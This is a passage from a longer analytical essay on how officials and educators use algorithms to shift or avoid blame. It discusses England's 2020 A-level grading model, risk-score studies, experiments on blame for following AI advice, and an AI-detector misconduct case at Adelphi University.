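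Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between anticipatory blame avoidance, before anything has gone wrong, and reactive blame avoidance, afterwards. For example, a district might buy software so that nobody can accuse its staff of favouritism (anticipatory), or blame the software after parents complain (reactive). Officials who blame an algorithm may have adopted it for quite different reasons, so their blaming it does not show that they adopted it to avoid blame.

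### Three kinds of strategy

An algorithm can help with all three kinds of strategy that, according to *The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011), people in government and public services use to avoid blame. Agency strategies concern who has the task, presentational strategies concern what people say about it, and policy strategies concern which rules they follow.

Outsourcing a judgment is an agency strategy if it shifts blame to the supplier along with the work. Houston's school district, for instance, used a company's software to rate teachers. When a teacher disputed a rating, the district could point to a formula that it did not own and could not disclose. But the district had chosen the supplier and had decided to let the ratings affect bonuses and dismissals. Outsourcing may also reduce scrutiny of the task because, as Wang points out, the public has little oversight of such companies.

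Calling a result objective is a presentational strategy. A college might score applications for hardship grants and interview the 200 applicants with the highest scores. It could tell the applicant ranked 231st that "an objective analysis of your data" did not support an interview, or it could give the applicant's rank and explain that the dean had decided to hold 200 interviews. Both letters would be accurate, since the software is objective in the sense that it treats identical records identically, but only the second identifies someone the applicant can ask why there were not 250 interviews.

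Following a score as a fixed rule is a policy strategy for avoiding blame. *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) reports that Hood included "formulae, algorithms, computer programs" among such strategies because they limit the decision-maker's discretion and therefore their responsibility. Suppose a university sends every essay that an AI detector scores above 80% to a misconduct hearing. The lecturer can say that the rule left no choice, and the dean can say that it treats everyone alike. Whoever picked 80% made a choice about how many innocent students would face a hearing, but a student sent to one may never meet that person. In the threshold model described earlier, the rule also gives the lecturer more to lose by overriding the score.

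None of these arrangements is improper in itself. Suppliers may have expertise that a school lacks, and a fixed rule prevents a lecturer from quietly letting off a favourite student. Hood distinguishes positive from negative blame avoidance. A principal who fears criticism might insist on testing a detector before anyone uses it, which protects the principal and the students.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

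The best-known example of officials blaming an algorithm in education is the grading of A-levels in England in 2020. A-levels are exams that many students take at 18, and universities use the results to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and a model produced the grades instead. This was closer to full automation than to an algorithm-informed decision, because teachers could not override the model's grades.

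At the end of March, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange for students to receive grades without exams and, as far as possible, to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years. The Education Secretary sets education policy for England, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Ofqual is a non-ministerial department headed by a Chief Regulator, so it works at some distance from ministers.

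Schools then submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and the student's rank within the group. Ofqual developed a model to standardise these judgments across schools. For large groups, the model started with the school's recent grades in that subject, adjusted them if the new group had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous groups, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. For these groups, it did not use the teachers' proposed grades directly. Those grades counted for more in smaller groups, and students in groups of five or fewer generally received them unchanged.

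In an invented example, a group of 20 students has earlier exam results that match those of previous groups. In recent years, 10% of the school's students in this subject got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D.

| Grade | Proposed by teachers | Awarded by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 4 |

The teachers think the top five students deserve an A, but the model allows only two As, so the students ranked third to fifth get a B. The students ranked ninth to thirteenth drop from B to C, and those ranked seventeenth to nineteenth drop from C to D. In total, 11 of the 20 students drop a grade. Even if the third-ranked student were the best mathematician the school has had in years, they could not get an A unless the teachers had ranked them higher.

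Scotland, which has its own exams, published its results first. The Scottish Government had also used standardisation, and it abandoned the adjusted grades within days. The University of Stirling's *The standardisation process failed during the COVID-19 exams fiasco* (2021) describes how critics there focused on the unequal reductions in grades and paid less attention to the overall rise after teacher assessment and standardisation, which had favoured poorer students.

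English students got their results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted, according to the education website EdCentral. As in Scotland, the reductions were concentrated in more deprived areas. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry years later that she "could not believe" England had run into the same problem a week after the row in Scotland.

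Ministers had also changed the appeal arrangements at the last minute. In the House of Commons debate *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), an opposition MP complained that new grounds for appeal had appeared less than two days before the results. On 17 August, after protests from students, parents and schools, Ofqual and Williamson abandoned the model. Students received the grade their teachers had proposed, or the model's grade if it was higher.

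Sally Collier, who led Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The next day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. That same day, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because Johnson wanted new official leadership there. Williamson stayed in office for another year.

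People had made every important choice, and the model did roughly what its designers had built it to do, which was to keep grades in line with earlier years by using each school's past results. The word "mutant" wrongly suggests that the model had developed in a way nobody intended.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Cancel the exams | The government |
| Keep the national distribution close to earlier years | The Education Secretary |
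| Distribute grades by each school's past results | Ofqual |
| Give teachers' grades more weight in small groups | Ofqual |
| Rank the students | Schools |
| Add late grounds for appeal | The Education Secretary |

Nerlich (2020), writing on a University of Nottingham blog a week after Johnson's remark, called it part of a "blame-shifting language game". In Hood's terms, the remark was a presentational strategy, and Ofqual's separation from the department also offered an agency strategy. Neither strategy fully protected ministers. The opposition MP in the Commons blamed Williamson for pushing for the algorithm, and newspapers and letter-writers mocked the phrase.

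Later evidence suggests that at least some people foresaw the problem. Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, told the inquiry he had warned Williamson that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying would cause "serious unfairness". Coles recalled Williamson replying that Coles might be right but it was too late to do anything, the education magazine Tes reported. Williamson did not remember saying this, and blamed the mistake on "groupthink" across the UK about standardisation. Johnson told the inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, according to the BBC. The inquiry has yet to publish its findings on children and young people, so these remain competing accounts.

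Officials also argue about who was at fault when no algorithm is involved. In the same hearings, Johnson said that Slater should have realised the department needed a plan for closing schools, while Slater told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody in government had asked for one. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) used two earlier exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, to test whether ministers accept personal blame only after trying everything else. The later version of the study, *Testing times*, reports partial support for this hypothesis.

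The International Baccalaureate's grades had caused a similar outcry when they came out on 6 July, more than five weeks before the A-level results. One organisation had cancelled the exams, chosen the method and issued the grades, so it had no separate regulator to blame. But it had more control over information. Ofqual published an account of its model, which let outsiders work out why a strong student at a historically weak school had lost a grade. International Baccalaureate students could easily identify the responsible organisation, but without such an account they had much more trouble identifying the choice that had harmed them.

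### When blame helps to find who is responsible

Hood argues that blame has some value because it can help to pin down responsibility. The A-level protests partly did this. They began with complaints about an algorithm, and within weeks MPs were demanding documents about what the Prime Minister and Education Secretary had done.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, develop a similar idea for AI. They agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they think investigators should treat blame directed at it as a clue to what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint: that nobody understands the system, that it took control away from people, and that it did something morally unacceptable. Blaming the computer can still shield the people behind it, a danger that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces back to work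 from 1996.

Killoran and Park's categories help sort the A-level complaints. A student who could not find out why a B had become a C needed a better explanation from Ofqual. A teacher who objected that the model had ignored the proposed grade was objecting to how much authority Ofqual had left to teachers. A parent who thought it wrong to mark down a student because of other students' past results was challenging the method itself, and would have objected even if a clerk had done the arithmetic by hand. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they have not tested whether their categories lead investigators to the right people. Still, the categories give a school a more useful way to handle an angry complaint than dismissing it as a misunderstanding of technology.

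An organisation can also shift blame in the opposite direction, from the algorithm to the people using it. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients. The company denies wrongdoing, saying the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. A supplier of school software could give a similar answer if its product wrongly flagged a student.

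### Evidence on why organisations adopt algorithms

Public bodies might want algorithms because they help them avoid blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger looked for evidence of this in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which adopted COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, in 2009. Criminal justice seemed a likely place to find it because a serious crime by a released defendant can make the news. The researchers read documents and interviewed six people, including lawyers, administrators and elected officials. Most of the six had helped decide whether and how to introduce such tools.

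The interviewees talked mainly about uncertainty, and none mentioned protection from blame. One compared decisions without the tool to throwing darts at a board. Another said it had once been hard to get lenient deals for people caught selling drugs for the first time, because prosecutors could not tell who the serious dealers were. Prosecutors agreed more readily once they could see a low risk score. Some interviewees also mentioned the cost of imprisonment, which had become a concern when the county was planning a new jail.

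That silence is weak evidence. Hartmann and Wenzelburger did not ask about blame directly because the subject was sensitive, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have preferred not to raise it. People who helped to introduce a tool also have reason to describe it favourably. The prosecutors may have acted as they did because a low score convinced them that a defendant was safe, or because it gave them something to point to if the defendant reoffended.

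One interviewee did say that after the county adopted the tool, judges began asking whether anyone had done a COMPAS assessment, and a lawyer who hadn't arranged one needed to have a reason. People can therefore come to use an algorithm to protect themselves even if nobody bought it for that purpose.

Judges spoke more openly in a second study, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American counties about how they used risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to such hearings. Several feared news coverage, and judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow.

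Esthappan found that judges cited risk scores when doing so was politically useful and set them aside otherwise. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed, all in one Midwestern court, opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason. One judge admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision that a victim opposed.

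This is good evidence that some officials use scores as a presentational strategy. Esthappan concludes that the scores mainly help judges justify harsh decisions, but the judge's admission concerned a lenient one, setting bond for a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. It fits better with judges citing a score for whichever decision needs defending. The interviews cannot show how often the scores changed a decision. They also provide little evidence about why courts adopted the tools, since state officials, not judges, contract developers to design them.

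### Inferring a motive from an effect

Almost any algorithm can spread blame, because it puts another party between a decision and the person who makes it. So if a tool spreads blame, that is little evidence of why an organisation adopted it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of districts that buy early-warning systems do so mainly to avoid blame, and the rest mainly to help students. Suppose also that the system makes blame easier to shift in 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Among 1,000 such districts, the system would have this effect in 270 of those that bought it mainly to avoid blame and 560 of the others. An observer who learns that a district's system makes blame easier to shift should therefore only slightly raise the probability that the district bought it mainly to avoid blame, from 30% to about 33%.

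The A-level case shows how easily blaming an algorithm after it fails can be confused with adopting one in order to have a scapegoat. *Gavin Williamson, Ofqual and the great A-level blame game*, an article in The Conversation, argues that governments like to use algorithms to take the politics out of difficult issues, and that politicians shift blame when a policy fails. Johnson's remark is strong evidence that politicians shift blame, but much weaker evidence that ministers wanted a scapegoat in March. At that point they had to find a way to award grades without exams, and they openly stated their reason for standardising them. Without adjustment, grades would have risen sharply, and students at schools with generous teachers would have gained an advantage.

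*The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* also points out that the governments of all four UK nations made very similar choices at similar times. That suggests they were responding to a shared problem, although a shared fear of blame for inflated grades could have produced the same pattern. The model also gave ministers little protection from blame. They reduced the anger in August by dropping it and accepting teachers' grades, and when the pandemic disrupted exams again in 2021, England relied on teachers' grades without a comparable model. Shifting blame may not be the best way for a leader to keep public support. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

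Better evidence of motive would be conduct that makes sense for someone avoiding blame but not for someone trying to help students. A manager who wants an early-warning system to find students in trouble has a reason to check how often its flags are right, while one who mainly wants to use it as a defence has less reason to check and may prefer not to know. Suppose 60% of the blame-avoiding districts in the example never check, compared with 20% of the others. Among 1,000 districts, 180 of the 300 blame-avoiding districts and 140 of the 700 others would have failed to check, so about 56% of the districts that never check would be avoiding blame. Inferring that motive from a failure to check would still be wrong in almost half of cases, because some districts that want to help students have nobody with the time or skill to compare last year's flags with what happened.

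## Whether following an algorithm reduces the blame a person receives

A counsellor who follows an algorithm's flag to be safe and a minister who blames a formula both expect observers to blame them less because an algorithm was involved. Experiments testing this expectation have produced seemingly contradictory results. Some found that people blamed the human less, some found no difference, and others found that people held the human more responsible. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the person did with the algorithm and whom the researchers compared them with.

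### A judge's mistake

The closest test for public officials is a pair of American survey experiments. In the first, about 2,800 people read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The defendant then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decides alone or first gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

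The researchers preregistered the prediction that agreeing with the algorithm would reduce blame and disagreeing would increase it. Instead, respondents blamed the judge more in both cases than when the judge decided alone, by about 9% of the scale (roughly 0.8 of a point) for agreeing and about 6% for disagreeing. Both effects were small, and neither agreeing nor disagreeing made respondents less willing to vote for the judge. Blame did not differ significantly by whether the advice came from the algorithm, the officer or both.

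Respondents blamed the algorithm when it recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. A principal who says the software recommended a decision may therefore make parents angry with the supplier without making them less angry with the school.

The second experiment, with 1,423 people, left out the probation officer and compared a judge who decided alone, one who agreed with the algorithm and one who disagreed with it. The differences were in the same direction as before but were smaller and not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that the algorithm did not reduce the blame a judge received than that it increased it.

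Respondents' judgments varied with their trust in experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. When the judge accepted it, they assigned about 17% less blame, although that estimate was uncertain. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority of the sample, blamed a judge who rejected the advice more than one who had decided alone. Many of the others apparently thought it was reasonable to ignore an expert.

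Some respondents also thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had abdicated by letting it decide. They said the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and they assigned more blame. The researchers estimated that this reaction explained about two thirds of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame was tiny in the second experiment, and people who already blamed the judge may have mentioned abdication to justify their rating. If abdication does explain the extra blame, a counsellor who can say how a flag fitted what they knew about the student should receive less blame than one who can only cite the score. The experiments did not vary the judge's explanation, so they did not test this.

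### Punishments and rewards in money

Blaming someone in a survey costs nothing. Two other experiments let people change the pay of the person they were judging.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) studied full delegation, in which a person hands over the task itself. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For about half of them the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could add up to €4 to the decider's pay or take up to €4 away, and set the amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome.

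| Who gave the wrong answer | Average reward, human delegate available | Average reward, algorithm available |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate | €0.83 | €1.30 |

Deciders received 44 cents more when the algorithm they had delegated to failed than when they failed themselves. They received only 10 cents more when a human delegate failed, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. When the answer was right, delegating to an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to what deciders received. Feier and colleagues concluded that machines may help people to evade punishment.

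Their data support that conclusion only weakly. The average adjustments were rewards, so the typical decider gained a larger bonus rather than avoiding a fine. The 44-cent gain only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers did not report testing whether it was larger than the 10-cent gain. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, cite earlier evidence that points the other way, a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person.

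The other experiment concerned advice, which leaves the final choice with the person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), deciders chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice favouring one of the options, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decider.

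| What the decider read before choosing selfishly | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from AI | 6.03 |

In one study, following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Punishment did not differ between advice from a person and advice from AI, and the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of one point.

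We can apply the threshold model described earlier to these figures, using punishment in place of blame. Ignoring good AI advice drew 6.03 points and following bad AI advice drew 4.33, a ratio of about 1.4. Someone who wanted only to minimise punishment would override advice if its chance of being wrong exceeded 58%. Following the advice gave some protection from punishment, but far less than in the earlier example, where the threshold was 80%.

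Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility between the decider and the adviser. When deciders had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to an AI. They therefore saw the decider as slightly more responsible after AI advice, but did not pay to punish the decider more. The researchers treat the responsibility ratings as exploratory.

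### Sharing a task with a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between human and AI partners in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, a set of four studies with 1,801 online participants. The studies described a two-member team that processes bank loans. One member is always human, and the other is either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but does not establish which member caused it.

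Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another person. The difference was 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first study and roughly 9 to 14 points in the others. In the fourth study, participants gave an employee called Jo 64 points of responsibility when Jo worked with an AI and 55 when Jo worked with a colleague. Participants who imagined themselves in Jo's position gave themselves 56 and 45. They were more lenient towards themselves, but an AI partner raised both ratings by about the same amount.

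Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others set, so any real discretion seems to belong to the human. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the human's responsibility. The researchers found no sign that people took on responsibility because AI threatened their self-worth, or that the effect depended on how much of a mind they thought the AI had.

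The finding recurred in all four studies, though none was preregistered. In three of them, the scale divided responsibility between the two team members, so Jo's 64 points left 36 for the AI. The results show that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a human colleague. Because no version of the story had an employee working alone, the studies do not show whether people hold someone who works with an AI more responsible than someone who decides alone.

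Research on other shared tasks has found similar results, with one exception. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that almost 5,000 people considered accidents in which a driver and a partly automated car had both made mistakes, and blamed the driver more. But *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference when the human and the machine each acted independently. Across three studies of driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants, people blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

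Autonomy could explain this exception, since Meier and colleagues described machines that acted on their own. An early-warning system that shows a counsellor a risk score is more like the bank's AI. If people reason about schools the same way, most of the responsibility will stay with the counsellor.

Blame may also depend on whether the decider receives the algorithm's advice directly or through other people. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński's research on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation were blamed more than managers who relied on a human team that had used AI tools. The summary does not give the size of the effect. By analogy, a principal might be blamed less for acting on a staff committee's advice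 than for acting directly on a risk score, even if the committee merely repeats the score.

### How deciders feel and act

The same marketing managers felt more responsible when they worked directly with AI and became less willing to make questionable decisions. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* describes a similar reaction in three recruitment experiments. More than 400 managers considered whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. In morally neutral scenarios, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

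One plausible reason is that a human resources specialist can vouch for a recommendation, so the manager can assume that somebody has already thought about the ethics. Experienced managers seem to understand this. In research by Aschauer and others, cited by Leib and colleagues, managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms.

Feeling responsible does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) studied people choosing among job applicants ranked by an AI. Those who looked at more information about the applicants made better selections, but reminding people of their responsibility did not change this relationship.

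People react differently when they can delegate the whole decision. Hüholt and Szech gave participants a choice between a $5 donation for a mosquito net protecting one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. For some participants, the researchers paid the donation. Instead of choosing, participants could delegate to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. In the first of two studies, with 800 people, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 7% of those offered a person. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

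If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the decision has real consequences. Delegation to AI rose from 26% for hypothetical donations to 30% for real ones, but delegation to humans fell from 21% to 16%. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale for a human delegate and a further 0.2 for an AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

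In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, while 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people talked themselves into trusting the AI. They point out that participants who could delegate to an AI rated its capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. The difference is small, and a real choice may have made people think harder about what AI can do. More than two thirds of participants made the decision themselves.

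Aversion to algorithms can also outweigh the wish to avoid blame, as Maasland and Weißmüller found in *Blame the Machine?* (2022). They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would let an algorithm decide on promotions or dismissals. Participants were somewhat more inclined to hand over dismissals, the more unpleasant task, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first and how much they trusted it and human judgment.

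Some kinds of delegation also make misconduct easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, which nobody else could see. In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The proportion fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, 50% when they chose examples to train it, and 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

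The dial let people profit from a lie without specifying one. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The vagueness of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. A manager who tells a supplier to "catch as many future dropouts as possible" is in a similar position, because the manager hasn't said how many families the school may call in unnecessarily.

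### Why the results differ

The results are easier to reconcile when grouped by comparison.

| Study | What the person did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge experiments | Followed an algorithm's advice | Deciding alone | Slightly more blame, then no clear difference |
| Leib and colleagues | Followed selfish AI advice | Choosing without advice | A fifth less punishment |
| Feier and colleagues | Delegated to an algorithm that failed | Failing themselves | 44 cents more reward |
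| Judge experiments | Followed an algorithm's advice | Following a probation officer | No clear difference |
| Leib and colleagues | Followed selfish AI advice | Following selfish human advice | No difference in punishment |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shared a task with an AI | Sharing it with a colleague | 7 to about 14 points more responsibility |

An algorithm protected people from blame no more than human advice or a human colleague did, and sometimes less. The results conflict mainly in comparisons with deciding alone.

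The person's role may explain part of that conflict. Society appoints judges to use their judgment, so a judge who seems to adopt an algorithm's answer has neglected the job. The people Leib and colleagues studied held no office, so they neglected no duty by taking advice on how to divide some points. Educators resemble judges in that schools employ them partly for their judgment of students.

The wrongs also differed, since the judge made a mistake, whereas the other deciders knowingly took money that could have gone to a charity. Advice can partly excuse a selfish choice by making it seem like someone else's idea. It is less of an excuse for an honest mistake, where nobody doubts the person's motives and the complaint is about their care or competence.

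Participants in the puzzle experiment could not correct the algorithm's answer once they had fully delegated to it, while the judge could have rejected the advice. People may more readily excuse someone who could no longer intervene than someone who made the final decision. A counsellor acting on a flag usually makes the final decision, at least formally.

The studies also measured blame differently. Survey respondents were free to blame both the judge and the algorithm as much as they liked, while evaluators in the advice experiment had to pay to punish and could punish only the decider. No experiment has varied all of these features together, so each explanation remains a conjecture.

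### Cover that observers do not grant

Kentucky's judges became more lenient once the law recommended leniency, possibly because they expected the recommendation to protect them from blame. But survey respondents did not blame a judge any less for having agreed with an algorithm.

The two findings are compatible because people act on the blame they expect. The educator in the earlier example, who followed a recommendation despite thinking it 70% likely to be wrong, expected blame of 0.7 for following it and 1.2 for overriding it. If observers blame both mistakes equally, the true figures are 0.7 and 0.3. By following the recommendation, the educator then more than doubles their expected blame and makes the worse decision for the student.

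Such a misjudgment could last for years, because notorious mistakes are rare and an educator who makes one never finds out how parents would have reacted to the opposite choice. Participants in the puzzle experiment didn't anticipate observers' reactions either. The rewards favoured delegating to the algorithm, but 56% delegated to it and 46% to a person, a difference that could have been due to chance.

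Educators who fear overriding an algorithm may still be right. In the judge experiments, everyone knew about the mistake and the advice. In a school, people may discover mistaken overrides more often than mistakes made by following the algorithm, so overriding can bring more blame overall.

These experiments may also have surveyed the wrong audience, because a counsellor's career depends more on the principal and the district's lawyers than on the public. A principal who bought the system and told staff to use it may well resent an override that goes wrong, and may defend a counsellor who followed the rules. The experiments did not test how superiors react, but they do suggest that a counsellor who follows the flag could satisfy the principal and still face anger from parents.

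### Educators, parents and students

In these experiments, no parents or students judged an educator who had used an algorithm. Many participants in the puzzle experiment and the first donation study were university students, but they did not judge teachers or decisions about their own education. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers said how responsible AI and human markers seemed, but nobody judged the teachers for accepting a bad mark.

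Parents may react differently from survey respondents because they are judging a harm to their own child, often know the teacher, and will have to deal with the school again. The person who had lost money judged the decider only in the puzzle experiment, which found some leniency. But a lost bonus is a poor guide to how a family would respond to a false accusation of cheating.

The judge experiments covered only a release that ended in a death, not an unnecessary imprisonment. The closest school equivalent to that release is a counsellor who leaves a student without help. A teacher who wrongly accuses a student because of an AI detector makes the opposite mistake, which people may judge by a different standard.

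Researchers could give parents and students the same story, varying whether the educator decided alone, followed a colleague, followed an algorithm or overrode one, and ask how much they blame each of the educator, the principal and the supplier. Principals could say how they would treat the educator. If educators also predicted everyone's answers, researchers could see whether educators overestimate how much following an algorithm protects them, and with which group.

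## How responsibility is lost between educators, managers and system designers

Participants in most of these experiments knew who had made the decision and what the algorithm had advised, but a parent who complains about a real decision often knows neither. District officials may have chosen the software, a supplier's staff may have checked its output, and a principal may have acted on it, so each can truthfully say they made only part of the decision.

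Two recent American cases, one about an essay and the other about a bag of chips, are documented well enough to trace how responsibility was lost. Some older ideas about bureaucracies, computers and accidents help interpret them.

### Many hands, barriers and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson was dissatisfied with two common solutions. Holding the most senior official responsible for everything ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. Holding the whole organisation responsible treats an employee who objected the same as one who caused the harm. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's action or inaction contributed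 to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. By that test, the technician in the earlier example of the missing attendance data has an excuse, but the manager who ignored two emails does not.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with A. Feder Cooper and two others in 2022, reconsiders these barriers for systems that learn from data.

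One of the four is many hands, meaning that a software company may have nobody who is responsible for every decision about a product. Different teams write different parts, the product relies on other companies' software, and a problem with hardware such as a camera can look like a problem with the code. Machine learning adds more contributors, because companies often build on general-purpose models that other companies have trained. When such a product fails in a school, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model and never explained what it was unsuitable for, or with the company that used it without checking. The article treats tracing these harms as a solvable technical problem, even if a difficult one.

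Nissenbaum called another barrier "bugs", meaning errors that people excuse as inevitable in any large program. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. The article gives the hypothetical example of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers could describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. The supplier of the early-warning system described earlier could say the same about each of its 270 false flags. But one of those flags might have resulted from an error somebody could have prevented, such as a clerk entering the same absences twice.

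Computers also make convenient scapegoats. Once people have one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Johnson encouraged this with his remark about a "mutant algorithm". Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies sell software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for its effects.

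The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases in which people blame someone who had little control. In a 2019 article of the same name, Elish called this position a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly with unreliable speed readings. The pilots made serious mistakes, but people often blamed them without considering how the automation had put them in that position.

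A hypothetical case shows how these ideas differ. Suppose an AI detector wrongly flags a student's essay. If nobody can tell whether the model, a recent update or the university's settings caused the error, this is the problem of many hands, and nobody may be held responsible. If the supplier's engineers know that the update caused the error but dismiss it as the sort of thing software does, they are using the "bug" excuse. If the university orders a lecturer to use the detector, provides no way to check it, and then disciplines the lecturer for the error, the lecturer is in a moral crumple zone. Because a crumple zone can lead a school to blame somebody too quickly, finding a culprit does not mean the school has worked out what happened.

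### Newby v Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a World Civilization course. Newby has autism and belonged to a university support programme, and one of its tutors had helped with the essay. Marber (2026) recounts what followed in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the opinion that decided the resulting lawsuit.

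The professor gave the essay a zero. On 20 November, the professor met Newby and asked whether Newby had written it with Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text. Newby said no. The professor reported an academic integrity violation the same day, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin's AI detector, although Turnitin warns against acting on the score alone. The professor wrote in the report that Newby had admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had fabricated the essay, and recommended a three-hour course on avoiding such problems.

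Newby sent written objections to the university's academic integrity officer. Newby's parents had run the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. These results gave the officer a reason to look for evidence other than a detector's score, such as drafts or the tutor's recollection. They don't prove that Newby wrote the essay, especially since worried parents have little reason to mention an unfavorable result.

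On 3 December, the officer sent Newby a notice stating that the professor "has found you responsible" for a violation. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be unable to register for courses. The professor emailed Newby the next day, apparently surprised. The professor had thought that the officer's team would consider the file and "make their own decision", but the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The professor encouraged Newby to contest it.

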